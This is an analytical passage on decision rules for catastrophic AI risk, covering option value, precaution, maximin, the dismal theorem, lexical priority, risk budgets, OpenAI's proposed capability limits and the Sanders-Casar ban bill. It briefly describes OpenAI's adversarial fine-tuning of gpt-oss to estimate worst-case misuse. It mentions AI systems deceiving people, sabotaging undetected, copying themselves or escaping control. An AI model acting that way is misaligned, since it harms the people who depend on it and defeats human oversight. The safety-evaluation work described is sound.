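Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through use, and discover them sooner when use is wider.

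Gans's model has two periods. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 40 in each period. With learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harmful technology in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Suppose that lab tests would discover it half the time, and ignore discounting. The best level of adoption in the first period is then:

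| Initial probability of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible adoption | Learning by doing, irreversible adoption | Lab learning, irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Full | Full | 67 percent | None |
| 28 percent | None | Full | 43 percent | None |

At a 28 percent chance of harm, the expected damage of 11.2 exceeds the benefit of 10, so adopting the technology is not worthwhile if nothing can be learned about the harm. But if adoption is reversible, adopting in the first period is worth the small expected loss because adopters learn whether to continue. If adoption is irreversible, a limited trial is best in both rows, so learning by doing makes an optimist more cautious and a pessimist less cautious. With lab learning, waiting for the test results is best in both rows.

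The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Developers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful instructions for a weapon, but they can't easily test how it will change schools or elections, which depends on how millions of people respond. Learning by doing helps with an unrecoverable harm only if smaller failures with the same cause come first.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares less about the harms, or more about the gains, than society does. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case outcome by setting an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it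 would choose if it ran the technology itself, and updates the cap as evidence arrives.

The cap works because the company is biased only towards going too fast. If the company stays below the limit, it probably knows something the regulator doesn't, and slowing down is then good for society too. Under some further conditions, an adaptive speed limit is also the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would still want to follow later. That matters because companies may not take a rule seriously if they expect the regulator to drop it.

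Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and how to enforce them. Like a speed limit, a capability threshold ties further scaling to evidence, but companies set their own thresholds. In the model, the regulator sets the limit because the company's incentives differ from society's.

### What developers learn by holding weights back

In 2025, OpenAI faced a decision much like the one in the example when it prepared to publish the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests, and pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them on 5 August.

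Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how they trained it further on hacking challenges and, with access to a web browser, on biology tasks related to creating threats. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers and rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with open models that other developers had already published, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art.

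This was a sensible test for an irreversible decision. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't add new ones to copies already downloaded. The relevant risk is therefore how dangerous other people could make the model, not how it behaves on the day of release. OpenAI studied the worst case but didn't follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. It released the models because the worst case it found seemed tolerable.

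However, the researchers could only use the training methods they had in 2025. Methods improve, and the weights stay available to anyone who wants to try new ones. A longer delay would have revealed some of those improvements. The value of that delay depended on how likely the improvements were to change the decision (q in the example), which OpenAI's tests did not estimate.

The comparison with other open models matters because one developer gains little by waiting if another publishes something equally dangerous. Suppose a competitor publishes such a model in the first period with probability r, and a second dangerous model would add no further harm. Holding back with full learning is then worth 12 − 12r instead of 12, because the harm may happen anyway. Releasing now is still worth 6, so holding back is better only if r is below one half.

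Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. If those gaps persist, a leading developer that keeps its weights private can expect somebody else to publish the weights of a comparable model within three to seven months.

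The developer has to achieve whatever it hopes to gain by waiting within that time. A few months may be enough for software companies to fix many of the security flaws that a new model can find, but probably not enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine against an engineered virus. The estimates come from benchmark scores, so the gap in a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter.

The short gap reduces what one developer gains by waiting alone, but not what all developers would gain by waiting together. If none of them published the weights of models at a given level of ability until tests had settled whether doing so was safe, r would be zero and waiting would again be worth 12. But every developer able to build such a model would have to agree, because a single release would make one available to everyone.

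## Precaution: acting before the probabilities are known

An option-value calculation needs probabilities, but experts don't agree on the probability of a permanent loss of control over AI systems. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. The rules call for action against serious harm before scientists have established it, but differ in how much action they require and from whom.

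### Weak, strong and burden-shifting versions

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can accept this rule and still do nothing because the measures would cost too much. People who rank risks by expected value can accept it too, since they already take a 30 percent chance of a large loss into account.

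A strong version of the precautionary principle requires the government to stop or restrict any activity that might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is weak and stopping is expensive.

One version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists wrote in 1998, puts that burden on whoever proposes an activity instead of on the public. This matters most when there is little evidence either way, because the side with the burden then loses.

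Putting the burden of proof on developers doesn't have to be drastic, because the strictness depends on the standard of proof. Drug companies must show regulators that a new medicine is safe and effective, yet regulators approve cancer drugs with severe side effects because the benefits are larger. Suppose the best available tests can show that a model's chance of causing disaster is below 1 percent, but not that it is any lower. A developer could then meet a 1 percent standard, but no developer could meet a 0.1 percent standard, however safe its model, so the stricter standard would amount to a ban until testing improves.

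### Sunstein's two narrower principles

Sunstein rejects strong precaution as a general rule, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he defends two narrower principles. One of them, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, turns his option-value conception of irreversibility into a rule for regulators.

The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle has several versions. Suppose a disaster would cost 10,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10. The mildest version only requires regulators not to ignore the disaster because it is unlikely or hard to picture, so they would spend up to 10 to prevent it. A stronger version adds a margin, much like an insurance premium, so they might spend 15. The most aggressive version applies when nobody can assign a probability. Regulators then use maximin, comparing options only by their worst outcomes. If they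 could prevent the disaster for certain, they would spend up to 10,000.

The extinction of a beetle species is irreversible but not catastrophic. A flu pandemic that killed ten million people would be catastrophic, but societies could recover from it. An unrecoverable harm from AI would fall under both principles.

### When the worst case should decide

Maximin leads to absurd choices in ordinary life. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so under maximin they should take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is.

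The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, the first three of which he takes from John Rawls:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about anything they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
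4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so nobody can veto a project by inventing a disaster.

Harsanyi's job-seeker fails the first two conditions, because airlines have accident records and a better job is worth a lot.

Building AI systems that people might permanently lose control of meets the third condition and probably the first. The second is much more doubtful. Healthy people in rich countries may feel they can do without superintelligence, but someone dying of a disease it might cure will not. Bostrom in effect denies this condition when he argues about the people who die during a delay, so people can accept Gardiner's rule and still disagree about whether it applies to advanced AI.

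Maximin also gives no guidance when every option has the same worst outcome. If a company holds back, a careless competitor might still lose control of an equally capable system. The worst case is then a permanent loss of control whether or not the company builds the system, even if its restraint would make that outcome less likely.

### A separate rule for ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues argue that ordinary risk management suits most hazards but not those that can end in ruin. Repeatedly taking even a small risk of ruin makes ruin nearly certain, so they think cost-benefit analysis should not apply to such risks. They use "ruin" only for harm that can spread through a whole system, such as the global ecosystem or food supply. They would require anyone proposing an activity that carries this risk to show that it is safe.

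"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) applies its precautionary rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed, but not to nuclear power on a limited scale, because the damage from an accident stays fairly local. By the same reasoning, a faulty hiring system calls for ordinary risk management, but a model that can copy itself across the internet might fall under the precautionary rule.

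The rule depends entirely on this first classification, which people can get wrong. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence on genetically modified crops in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were less safe than others. Taleb and colleagues could reply that twenty years without a disaster is weak evidence against a rare one, but the same is true of many technologies they would allow. Without some minimum standard of plausibility, like Gardiner's fourth condition, the rule could forbid almost anything that spreads.

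### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar worry from inside expected-value reasoning. His *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) contains what he called the dismal theorem. It depends on how economists usually measure well-being. If c is consumption as a share of today's level and γ measures risk aversion, the standard utility function is

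U = c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 2, this is −1/c. A disaster that left people with a tenth of today's consumption would lower utility from −1 to −10, a loss of 9. One that left them with a hundredth would cause a loss of 99. The loss grows about tenfold at each step, so the total depends on how fast the probabilities shrink. Here are two invented cases:

| Consumption left | Loss of utility | Probability, thin tail | Expected loss added | Probability, fat tail | Expected loss added |
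|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 1 percent | 0.09 | 1 percent | 0.09 |
| 1 percent | 99 | 0.01 percent | 0.01 | 0.25 percent | 0.25 |
| 0.1 percent | 999 | 0.0001 percent | 0.001 | 0.063 percent | 0.62 |
| 0.01 percent | 9,999 | 0.000001 percent | 0.0001 | 0.016 percent | 1.56 |

With the thin tail, the total expected loss settles at about 0.10 however many rows the analyst adds. Each row adds more than the one before when the tail is fat, so the total grows without limit if the table continues. An analyst using the fat tail gets an expected loss of 0.09 by stopping after the first row and 2.5 by stopping after the fourth, which is 28 times as much.

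Weitzman expects fat tails because people have limited data. Even if the logarithm of consumption, y, follows a bell curve, nobody knows exactly how wide the curve is. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a distribution whose tail shrinks only as a power of y. The value of an extra unit of consumption is e^(−γy), which grows exponentially as y falls. This growth outpaces the shrinking of the tail, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite, and people today should give up almost everything to provide it.

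Weitzman didn't recommend this. He set a minimum below which consumption could not fall, linked it to how much people would pay to avoid extinction, and showed that the answer depends heavily on that amount, about which there is hardly any evidence.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tails are very fat and the utility function makes losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Such a function implies that society should pay an unlimited amount to remove any chance, however small, of ending up with nothing, and people don't behave that way. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he added that the result also requires that society be unable to learn about the danger and act in time.

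His point about utility is convincing against an infinite answer. But an analyst who limits the loss has to choose the limit, and that choice largely determines the result. The point about learning works well for gradual warming, since governments can cut emissions faster if warming turns out worse than expected. It is weaker for a harm that is permanent by the time anyone notices it, as undetected sabotage by an AI system could be. The theorem doesn't refute expected-value reasoning, but analysts who apply that reasoning to unrecoverable harms should state where they cut the tail and how the ranking would change if they cut it elsewhere.

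### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's main objection to the strong principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option. Regulation and inaction both carry serious risks, so a rule against taking such risks forbids both. People miss this because they look at only some of the dangers, usually the new and vivid ones. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that people then used less heating, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself.

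The philosopher Daniel Steel answers this objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) by requiring proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions among those that pass this test.

Suppose a government adopts the rule "prevent anything that could realistically kill a million people" and uses it to ban advanced AI for fifty years. The ban could also realistically lead to a million deaths, if AI would have cured a common disease, so the rule forbids the ban too. Now suppose the rule covers only unrecoverable harms. Fifty years without advanced AI would be a great loss for people who die in that time, but society could still develop it later. This rule allows the ban, unless its opponents can show that going without AI would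 create a realistic risk of extinction, for instance from a pandemic that only AI could stop.

The precaution may still be ruled out as inefficient. If keeping models off the internet and their weights private would prevent the same harm, the government should do that instead.

Steel's requirement answers Sunstein's objection because it makes regulators apply the same rule to the harm a precaution causes as to the harm it prevents. It doesn't guarantee that at least one precaution will pass, since every option may carry a realistic chance of unrecoverable harm.

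### Peterson's impossibility proof

Martin Peterson, a philosopher, made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that a precautionary rule for choosing between acts conflicts with other principles that most people would accept. In plain words, these are his four axioms:

- **Precaution.** If one act is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, choose the other act.
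- **Dominance.** An act that turns out at least as well as another in every possible circumstance is at least as good.
- **Archimedes.** If a good non-fatal outcome becomes less likely relative to a worse one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Total order.** Any two acts can be ranked, and the rankings are consistent with each other.

A simplified example shows how the axioms conflict. Plans A and B both carry a 1 percent chance of ruin. If all goes well, A yields 20 and B yields 10, so by dominance A is at least as good as B. By the Archimedes axiom, lowering B's chance of ruin by some amount, perhaps to 0.9 percent, would make the two plans equally good. But by precaution, B is better than A as soon as B is any safer. B can't be both equal to A and better than A, so at least one axiom must be rejected.

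Thomas Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) rejects the Archimedes axiom, on the grounds that a fatal outcome and an ordinary gain may not be comparable in the way the axiom requires. This removes the contradiction, but someone who keeps the other axioms then has to prefer a 0.999 percent chance of ruin to a 1 percent chance, even if the safer plan gives up nearly all the benefits.

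Boyer-Kassem also objects to Peterson's version of the precautionary principle, and this seems the better reply. The axiom applies to any difference in likelihood, no matter how small it is or how much must be given up to avoid it, which few defenders would endorse. It also requires people to know which act is likelier to be fatal, whereas Gardiner's rule is meant for cases where they have no reliable probabilities. Adding a threshold alone wouldn't help, because plans A and B would produce the same contradiction if precaution applied only to risks above 0.5 percent.

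The proof does not rule out burden-shifting rules, because they determine who must provide evidence and how much, without ranking every act by its chance of ruin. Peterson himself argued in 2007 that precaution works better as a guide to belief than to action. A regulator could treat a model as dangerous on fairly weak evidence, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and then weigh costs and benefits as usual.

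### OpenAI's proposed capability limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers across the industry would bear the burden of demonstrating sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. OpenAI already accepts a similar burden when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed one of its own thresholds.

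OpenAI's proposed limits on AI capability could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't specify where that limit should be, who would check that developers comply, or what would happen if a developer didn't.

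*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) rightly distinguishes a model's perplexity score from evidence that the model is safe. The score could show that a model is due for closer scrutiny, but reviewers would still have to decide whether people can monitor it well enough, and OpenAI doesn't say what evidence would be enough. The burden of proof is therefore on developers, but without a standard of proof nobody can tell whether the rule is strict or lax.

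It is also unclear whether limits that rise with human abilities would count what people can do with AI tools. If they did, better AI would raise the limit on AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) considers the whole proposal a fancy way of setting no limits. That criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands but too harsh on the principle, because a threshold that a developer could not pass without good evidence would be a real limit.

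Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. This ranks two certain outcomes, but a developer has to choose between not building a system and building one with some chance of losing control. They don't say how large a chance they would accept. Someone following maximin would accept none, but OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

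### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 with a much stronger rule. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system counts as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations.

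After the pause, companies would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The burden of proof and the way out are different for each part of the bill:

| Rule | Who has to prove what | What would lift the restriction |
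|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers, that their safeguards are sufficient | Evidence of safeguards, starting with monitoring; no standard or judge yet |
| The bill's pause | Nobody | A fully staffed department with clear rules |
| The bill's approval system | Developers, that they meet the department's rules | The department's approval |
| The bill's ban on superintelligence | In a criminal case, prosecutors, that the system met the definition | Only a new law |

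No evidence about safety would end the pause. If the department quickly wrote weak rules, development could resume without any technical progress on control. If Congress failed to fund the department, the pause would continue even if researchers had solved the control problem.

The permanent ban doesn't shift the burden of proof to developers, because a developer with perfect evidence of safety would still be breaking the law. It is closest to a strong precautionary principle, and some supporters defend it with reasoning similar to maximin. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Because he accepts that the gains could be enormous, he would have to defend Gardiner's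 second condition in particular.

The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. These traits include the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction, and automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weak for permanent harms, since a law that applied only after the harm would come too late.

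The magazine's stronger objection is that the rule is too broad. The bill's sponsors said when they introduced it that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the rule would make today's leading models illegal. Regulators can't use a test that all of those models fail to decide which of them is dangerous.

### The benefits that precaution gives up

Critics of precaution think such rules give no weight to the benefits of technology. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best-case ones from happening. The investor Marc Andreessen claims in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder.

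Casar answers that the bill would leave many AI systems alone, and Roll Call reports that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This answers only part of the objection, because some breakthroughs may need the advanced systems that the bill would pause or ban. Andreessen, in turn, counts the people AI might save but leaves out the chance that it kills or disempowers everyone, so he can't show that the other side has its priorities wrong.

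The loss from a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit that arrives three years late loses about 8 percent of its value, although people who die in the meantime never receive it. A permanent ban would deny it to everyone. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, opposes a ban that is permanent and unilateral. He supports an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, until people have better ideas about regulation and alignment.

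Both of those features weaken the precautionary case. A permanent ban gives up the benefits even if researchers later learn how to control superintelligence, so a pause that ended at that point would pass Steel's efficiency test more easily. A unilateral ban may not prevent the harm at all if developers in other countries carry on. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, proposes international agreements and export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. But the domestic ban would take effect whether or not those agreements were in place, so Americans could give up the benefits while remaining exposed to the risk.

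## Lexical priority: ruling out trade-offs

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban a superintelligent system no matter how much good it might do. A rule that rules out trade-offs in this way gives one consideration lexical priority, so no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh any amount of a higher-ranked one. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses such a ranking to turn the precautionary principle into a quantitative rule for severe environmental harm.

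Philosophers usually illustrate lexical priority with a choice between one person's death and mild headaches for any number of people. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. Difficulties arise when a choice changes only the chance of a death, as almost every choice about AI does.

### Why lexical priority breaks the continuity axiom

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and ranks options by their average utility. One of its axioms is continuity. If outcome A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires some probability p at which a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

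Suppose A is a future with all the benefits of advanced AI, B is a future without them, and C is an unrecoverable harm. If their utilities are 100, 0 and −10,000, the gamble is as good as B when

100p − 10,000(1 − p) = 0

which gives p ≈ 0.99. Someone with these utilities would accept up to about a 1 percent chance of C to get A.

If avoiding C has lexical priority, no value of p makes the gamble and B equally good. B is better whenever p is below 1, because the gamble then has some chance of ending in C. At p = 1 the gamble is A, which is better than B. The Archimedes axiom in Peterson's proof is closely related to continuity, so defenders of precaution who reject the axiom are moving towards lexical priority.

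Giving C an infinitely negative utility would also break continuity, but it would make every chance of C equally bad, as an infinite severity score does. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* avoids this by giving each option two numbers, one for each rank. The second number, here the benefit, matters only when two options tie on the first. With these numbers, a doctor choosing between a drug with a 20 percent chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 percent chance correctly picks the safer drug.

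Smith doubts that morality has to satisfy continuity, since many people would refuse to risk a severe harm for a minor gain, however unlikely the harm. Yet most people will drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, although the trip has a tiny chance of killing someone.

### Three kinds of rule

Lexical priority for unrecoverable harm can take three forms. A decision-maker can minimise the probability of the harm before considering anything else, forbid any act whose risk is above a threshold, or prohibit certain acts outright. Unlike maximin, the first two use probabilities. The standard objections to such rules come from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) and Michael Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010).

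### Minimising the chance of catastrophe first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule is close to the first form. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, so he is not committed to what follows from applying it strictly.

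Like Peterson's precaution axiom, a strict version of lexical priority ranks a 0.999 percent chance of catastrophe with no benefits above a 1 percent chance with vast benefits. The difference in risk is 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is about 80,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, roughly half the number who die every day. Reducing the risk by that much is worth a large sacrifice, and a larger one if future generations count. But the strict rule requires giving up even a cure for every disease to achieve the reduction, and would still require it if the reduction were a billion times smaller.

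Benefits would hardly ever matter under this rule, because two options rarely have exactly the same chance of catastrophe. Huemer makes the same point about Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If Parfit were right, all charity would go to art and none to people whose lives are barely worth living, because money for an art school always has some chance of producing a masterpiece.

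One reply is to ignore very small probabilities. In *Morality Under Risk*, Chad Lee-Stronach (2018) imagines an official who puts road safety before passengers' pleasure. Raising the speed limit has a 0.1 percent chance of a harm of 1,000, an expected harm of 1. Keeping it has a 45 percent chance of a harm of 2, an expected harm of 0.9. Keeping the limit has the lower expected harm, so the official must keep it, however much passengers would enjoy the extra speed. But if the official ignores probabilities below 1 percent, the 0.1 percent chance no longer counts, and the official may raise the limit.

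This fixed cut-off is a poor remedy for unrecoverable harms because it would also exclude a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction from consideration. Lee-Stronach lets the cut-off vary with the stakes, so it could be far lower for extinction. But any risk just above the new cut-off would still override every benefit.

The results also depend on how people describe the possibilities. Martin Smith gives the example of a pile of 10 million pills, in which one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If the cut-off is 1 in 5 million, a person can ignore the chance of picking the poisoned pill. But each of the other pills is just as unlikely to be picked, so if the person lists every pill separately, all the outcomes fall below the cut-off and the person ignores them all. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that no rule for ignoring small probabilities can escape this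 dependence on description. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes that would be abnormal, rather than merely improbable. That may work for pills and car journeys, but nobody knows what is normal for an AI system unlike any before it.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) give a better reply in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, using ordinary expected utility theory. They put a ceiling on the total value of lower-ranked goods. Suppose that the first medical breakthrough from AI is worth 5, the next 2.5, the next 1.25 and so on, so that their total value never exceeds 10. If a catastrophe has a value of −1,000, no number of breakthroughs can make up for a certain catastrophe. But an extra 0.001 percent chance of catastrophe lowers expected value by only 0.01, so a few breakthroughs easily justify it. A risk above 1 percent lowers expected value by more than 10, so no number of breakthroughs can justify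 it. The ceiling therefore creates a risk threshold below which normal trade-offs apply, without violating continuity.

The drawback is that equal benefits to different people no longer count equally, as Smith objects. The tenth breakthrough may help as many patients as the first, but it counts about 1/500 as much. Lee-Stronach also points out a problem with deciding when the count restarts. If it restarts with every decision, a company could spread ten breakthroughs across ten releases and get a total of 50 instead of almost 10. If it never restarts, cures discovered a century ago make today's cures count for less.

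### Limits on each act, and on the total

Suppose the threshold under the second form is 1 percent, and two model releases each carry an independent 0.6 percent risk of catastrophe. The rule permits each release alone but forbids the pair, because their combined risk is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2 percent.

Huemer finds this paradoxical because, if it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, it should be right to do both. That condition can fail when one act changes what the other does. For example, cutting either of two wires might defuse a bomb, while cutting both would set it off. The two releases don't affect each other, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

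The natural reply is to apply the limit to the whole series of acts, as a risk budget. If the budget is 1 percent and the first release uses 0.6 percent, too little remains for the second. Huemer rejects this reply because a budget is too restrictive when there are many acts. Suppose that a legal system may run at most a 1 percent risk of ever punishing an innocent person, and that courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001 percent. At that level of doubt, a million convictions would almost certainly include an innocent person, so the budget would rule out even an extremely careful court system.

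That argument is convincing for courts but much less so for unrecoverable harms. A country that wrongly convicts ten people in a million can release them, compensate them and improve its procedures. An unrecoverable catastrophe ends the series, so people should limit its total probability across all releases. If a million releases together make ruin almost certain, it is right to forbid the series.

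A budget still needs careful design. Suppose that three releases carry risks of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 percent and bring benefits of 5, 50 and 20. A company that considers them in order, approving each one that keeps the total risk within 1 percent, will choose the first and third, for a benefit of 25. If it planned ahead, it would choose the second and third, for a benefit of 70 at the same total risk.

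Renewing the budget can also defeat its purpose, because a 1 percent risk every year gives a 63 percent chance of ruin over a century. If the budget starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total stays below 2 percent, but only 0.002 percent is available in the tenth year.

Someone also has to decide whose risks count toward a risk budget. If each company has its own budget, the total risk grows with the number of companies. If they share one, a release by one company can use up the budget and make another company's release wrong. Huemer thinks it absurd for a jury's standard of proof to depend on other juries' decisions, but this kind of dependence is reasonable for a danger that everyone shares, as it is for a fishing quota. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, point out that society accepts the combined risk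 from all AI companies, although most discussion concerns one company at a time.

Huemer shows why limiting the risk to each person, instead of the total, is not an acceptable way to avoid the paradox. A 10 percent limit would forbid a soldier to shoot a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, but would allow the soldier to launch a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, killing a million civilians, because each resident's risk is only 10 percent.

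### Prohibiting acts outright

Outright prohibitions often reduce to thresholds. For example, the rule "never release a model that will escape human control" will never apply if it requires the developer to be certain that the model will escape, and it forbids every capable model if any chance of escape is enough. If it applies only above some probability of escape, it is a threshold rule, and it permits each of the two 0.6 percent releases while forbidding them together.

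The solution is to prohibit acts that people can identify with certainty. A developer knows whether it has published a model's weights or connected a model to a weapons system. Huemer doubts that any widely held moral theory can use this solution, but regulators can write rules this way. Such rules target harm less accurately. A ban on publishing weights would cover many harmless models and would do nothing about a dangerous model that escaped from a company's own servers.

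Lee-Stronach accepts that the objection defeats rules that prohibit a kind of act regardless of the alternatives, but he thinks most moral theories can compare the available options instead. His article *Morality, Uncertainty* gives formal results about which theories can handle risk. The distinction matters for AI if every option is dangerous. If publishing a model's weights were the only way for hospitals to defend themselves against a more dangerous model, a strict ban would still forbid it, but a rule that compares options might allow it.

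### Where catastrophe begins

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi criticise maxipok for a different reason in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), arguing that futures can differ greatly in value even if no catastrophe happens. In their example, a strong world government would eliminate a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but lock in authoritarian control and make the future 5 percent less valuable.

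Let a future without either problem be worth 100 and extinction zero. Without the world government, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. With it, the expected value is 95. MacAskill and Assadi divide the difference into two parts:

(0.01 × 100) + (1 × −5) = −4

The first part is the gain from a lower chance of catastrophe. The second is the change in how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Only the first part counts under maxipok, so following it means choosing the world government.

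Ignoring the second part would be safe if almost every possible future were either nearly worthless or close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi are not persuaded by several arguments for this, such as the idea that any society good enough to survive will eventually discover what is right and do it. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is right and not care, and that groups with different values could divide up space's resources, so the future might achieve any fraction of its potential.

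Some readers of *Against Maxipok*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that maxipok is a heuristic and should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other simple rules. This defends maxipok only by giving up lexical priority, since people can overrule a heuristic when enough is at stake. Another reply is that most permanent changes for the worse may leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, in which case they already count as existential catastrophes. A third is that rival countries would find it much easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to preserve, which is a good reason to build treaties around preventing catastrophe.

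In the world government example, the result of a lexical rule also depends on how it defines catastrophe. If only drastic losses count, the rule requires accepting permanent authoritarian control to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction. If any permanent loss of society's ability to correct its course counts, the world government is a guaranteed catastrophe, and the rule rules it out. The expected values are 95 and 99 under either definition.

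MacAskill and Assadi still want to reduce existential risk, but they would also work on the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century. Their criticism is not a reason to give more weight to ordinary benefits, such as faster economic growth.

### Numerical limits in aviation, nuclear power and AI

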